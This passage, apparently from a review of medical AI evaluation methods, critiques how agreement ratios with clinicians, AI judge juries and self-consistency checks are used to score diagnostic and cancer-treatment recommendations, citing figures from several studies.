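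The measures were applied to 360 conversations in which a doctor or an AI model questioned someone acting as a patient. Seven resident physicians, doctors still in specialist training, each gave three diagnoses per conversation. The table shows results at the hardest setting.

| Model | RPAD, first diagnosis only | RRAD, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
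| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama 405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The ratios depend on a program that checked whether two diagnoses matched. The program counted a general diagnosis as a match for a more specific one, so vague answers could raise a system's score. It also counted pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, as a match for interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

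When Kopanichuk and colleagues used Cohen's kappa instead, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the residents overlapped completely with the residents' agreement with one another. They regard this as a weakness of kappa, but DeepSeek-V3's advantage may simply be small. In half the conversations, the doctor playing the patient knew which disease to portray. Scoring both the models and the residents against that disease would have tested more directly who was right.

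### Why matching clinicians does not establish good care

A system can get a high ratio by repeating popular mistakes. The table compares four hypothetical systems with oncologists A, B and C.

| AI system | Patients for whom it is right | RPAD at the hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 1.19 |
| Always gives the three oncologists' majority answer | 90% | 1.24 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 90% | 1.10 |
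| Makes independent mistakes | 70% | 0.92 |

The system that follows the majority scores higher than the perfect one, because it still agrees with the oncologists when two of them make the same mistake. Calderon and colleagues similarly proved that a system that always predicts the majority answer gets the highest possible score on their measure. A real system doesn't see the panel's votes, but it may still favour the most common opinion. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the AI system shares with people.

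The choice of clinicians also affects the result. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a system look good by comparing it with weak annotators. Even when the clinicians are excellent, these measures, like simple accuracy, count a harmless difference and a dangerous error equally.

Pooling annotators can also hide an AI's disagreement with one group of them. In a test of chatbot safety, Omar and colleagues found that four AI models passed when compared with all the annotators together, but only one passed within every demographic group. For cancer treatment, an evaluator could test an AI separately against surgeons, radiation oncologists and medical oncologists. Each test would need at least three readers from that specialty for every case.

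### AI judges

Many evaluators now use AI models as judges to mark free-text answers, and often justify this by comparing the judges with clinicians. On HealthBench, for example, Borgohain and Mariathas note that physicians' agreement with each other and their agreement with the AI judge both ranged from 55% to 75%.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of three AI models to rate the accuracy, completeness and clarity of answers to medical tasks. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the answers, with at least two rating each one. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They also tested BERTScore, a program that compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, which involves no clinical judgement.

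| Answers | AI jury and clinicians | BERTScore and clinicians | Pairs of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.426 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 25 replies to medical questions | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.520 |

Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43). The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% interval for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69 and the jury did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes. BERTScore also had a slightly higher figure than the clinicians overall, so a method can score higher without having better judgement.

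The comparison also favoured the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's average rating with the clinicians' average, but compared the clinicians with one another as individuals. Averaging cancels some of each person's quirks. If any two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.50, one clinician's ratings would correlate at 0.58 with the average of two others. A fairer test would compare one clinician and the jury separately with the average of the remaining clinicians.

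*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) has a similar imbalance. A jury of ten AI models checked whether clinical summaries contained key facts. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The jury met the study's non-inferiority standard, but part of its advantage may come from combining ten opinions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) gave their AI judge more specific instructions in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, a study of nasopharyngeal cancer. They used the records of 405 patients to write 17,688 criteria, each tied to one patient and one stage of care. Three clinical experts and the AI judge then applied the criteria to 108 answers about 12 cases.

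| Criteria | Experts and AI judge agreed | Experts agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Quality of the decision | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Use of evidence | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Patient's current status | 69.0% | 69.3% |

The judge came close to the experts on the three types of criteria listed separately. Agreement was lowest on the patient's current status, which includes whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision. The other criteria covered unsupported claims and safety, on which the judge agreed with the experts 84.8% and 91.2% of the time. Most of the overall four-point gap probably comes from these criteria, because the gaps in the other three are small. Evaluators should therefore be most careful about relying on this judge for safety.

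These are raw percentages. The AI systems met most of the safety criteria, so a judge that marked every one as met would also agree with the experts often. The sample of 12 cases is small, even though it produced thousands of individual ratings.

The outcome can also depend on which errors the evaluator counts. *RadMatch* (2026) presents a program that counts errors in radiology reports. On body CT scans, the program agreed with radiologists about as much as they agreed with one another on significant errors (0.45 against 0.40), but less on all errors (0.53 against 0.69).

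When an AI judge agrees with people more than they agree with one another, the reason may be consistency. People tire, forget a rule or read one answer more generously than the next. An AI judge that applies a single rule every time avoids much of this variation, even if the rule is only roughly right. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges and classified four as "super-consistent" because their agreement with people was well above the human average. One of the four, Mixtral 8x22B, dates from 2024 and is unlikely to have had better judgement than a newer Qwen3 model whose agreement was almost exactly at the human average.

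### Asking the same system ten times

Unell and colleagues studied how much an evaluator can learn without clinicians' labels. They gave each AI model the CancerGUIDE cases ten times, at a setting that allows its answers to vary. A model's self-consistency on treatment is the share of its ten answers to a case that lead to the most common treatment. If seven answers lead to surgery, the model's self-consistency is 0.7.

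Self-consistency on the guideline path is much stricter than self-consistency on treatment. It is path overlap calculated across all ten paths at once, so a node counts as shared only if every path contains it. Suppose nine paths contain the same five nodes, and the tenth also has five but shares only the first. Self-consistency is 0.9 on treatment but 1/9, or 0.11, on the path.

The researchers used AI to build six substitute benchmarks and checked whether these gave the models similar scores to the clinicians' labels.

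| Type of substitute | Versions | Source of the cases and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 | An AI model writes a patient's notes to fit a chosen guideline path, either directly or after filling in a structured record |
| Self-consistent | 2 | Real notes, labelled with a model's most common answer if its ten answers agree closely enough on treatment or on the path |
| Cross-model | 2 | Real notes, labelled with a path on which at least two models converge |

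The best consistency-based benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the clinicians' benchmark and a typical error of 0.08. The synthetic benchmark with structured records had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.90, but a typical error of 0.43. Since no model scored above 0.364 on treatment match against the clinicians' labels, the synthetic benchmark must have greatly overestimated the models' scores. The AI model that wrote the notes kept only those for which it could find or recognise the intended path, which may have removed the hardest cases and so raised the scores.

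An error of 0.08 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the seven strongest models, whose treatment match scores ranged from 0.298 to 0.364. The substitute could be used to separate Llama 3.3, which scored 0.112, from the rest, but not to distinguish reliably between the others. The correlation was also calculated from only eight models.

The self-consistent benchmarks score a model against its own most common answer and count inconsistent cases as wrong, so a model that recommended the same wrong treatment for every patient would get a perfect score for treatment. These benchmarks are therefore useful only for models whose consistency rises with their accuracy.

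### Predicting which answers are correct

Unell and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate whether each of a model's recommendations matched the clinicians' label. The classifier used the model's self-consistency, its agreement with other models and its scores on the substitute benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.804, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement with other models was the most useful signal, and the substitute benchmarks added little.

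The average somewhat overstates performance because it includes Llama, which had the highest AUROC, at 0.981. Unell and colleagues say that Llama's poor accuracy made the prediction task artificially easy. The other seven models averaged about 0.78. That could still help a hospital decide which recommendations a doctor should check first, but it is too low to justify leaving the rest unchecked.

Disagreement among a model's ten answers can also show where it has difficulty. The five most common points of disagreement accounted for about 40% of the model's errors against the clinicians' labels. Most of these points concerned staging or whether the patient's care complied with the guideline. CancerGUIDE's clinicians had also disagreed about compliance, and one had made a staging error, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

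### When consistency misleads

For most models, more consistent answers were more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception.

| Model | Correlation with path accuracy | Correlation with treatment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.794 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.477 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.647 | 0.129 |
| Average of eight models | 0.540 | 0.675 |

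DeepSeek-R1's paths tended to be less accurate when its ten attempts agreed more closely. Its overall treatment match was almost as high as the best model's, so an evaluator could not have detected this problem from its accuracy. The classifier's AUROC for DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.582, close to guessing, without information from other models, and about 0.70 with it. An evaluator without any clinicians' labels would not have known to handle DeepSeek-R1 differently.

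Repeated answers can reveal random errors, but not an error that the system makes every time. A model that always overlooks the same test result may recommend the same wrong drug ten times out of ten. Different models may also agree on the wrong drug if they all overlook that result. A model that alternates between two acceptable drugs will look unreliable if the benchmark treats them as different answers.

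Errors in the clinicians' labels also limit how well these methods can be validated. Suppose each case has one correct path and the labels are right about 80% of the time, as CancerGUIDE's agreement would imply. A classifier that identified every correct answer would then have an AUROC of only about 0.93, because the labels would mark some correct answers wrong. If the models and the clinicians made the same mistakes, a classifier could score higher by giving wrong answers high confidence. Unell and colleagues call for more double readings and for evaluations that account for clinicians' uncertainty.

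An evaluator who wants to rely on self-consistency should therefore have clinicians check some of the most consistent answers as well as the doubtful ones. At CancerGUIDE's rates, reading 30 cases with consistent answers would cost about $11,600. Even if the clinicians found no errors, the true error rate among consistent answers could be about one in ten.
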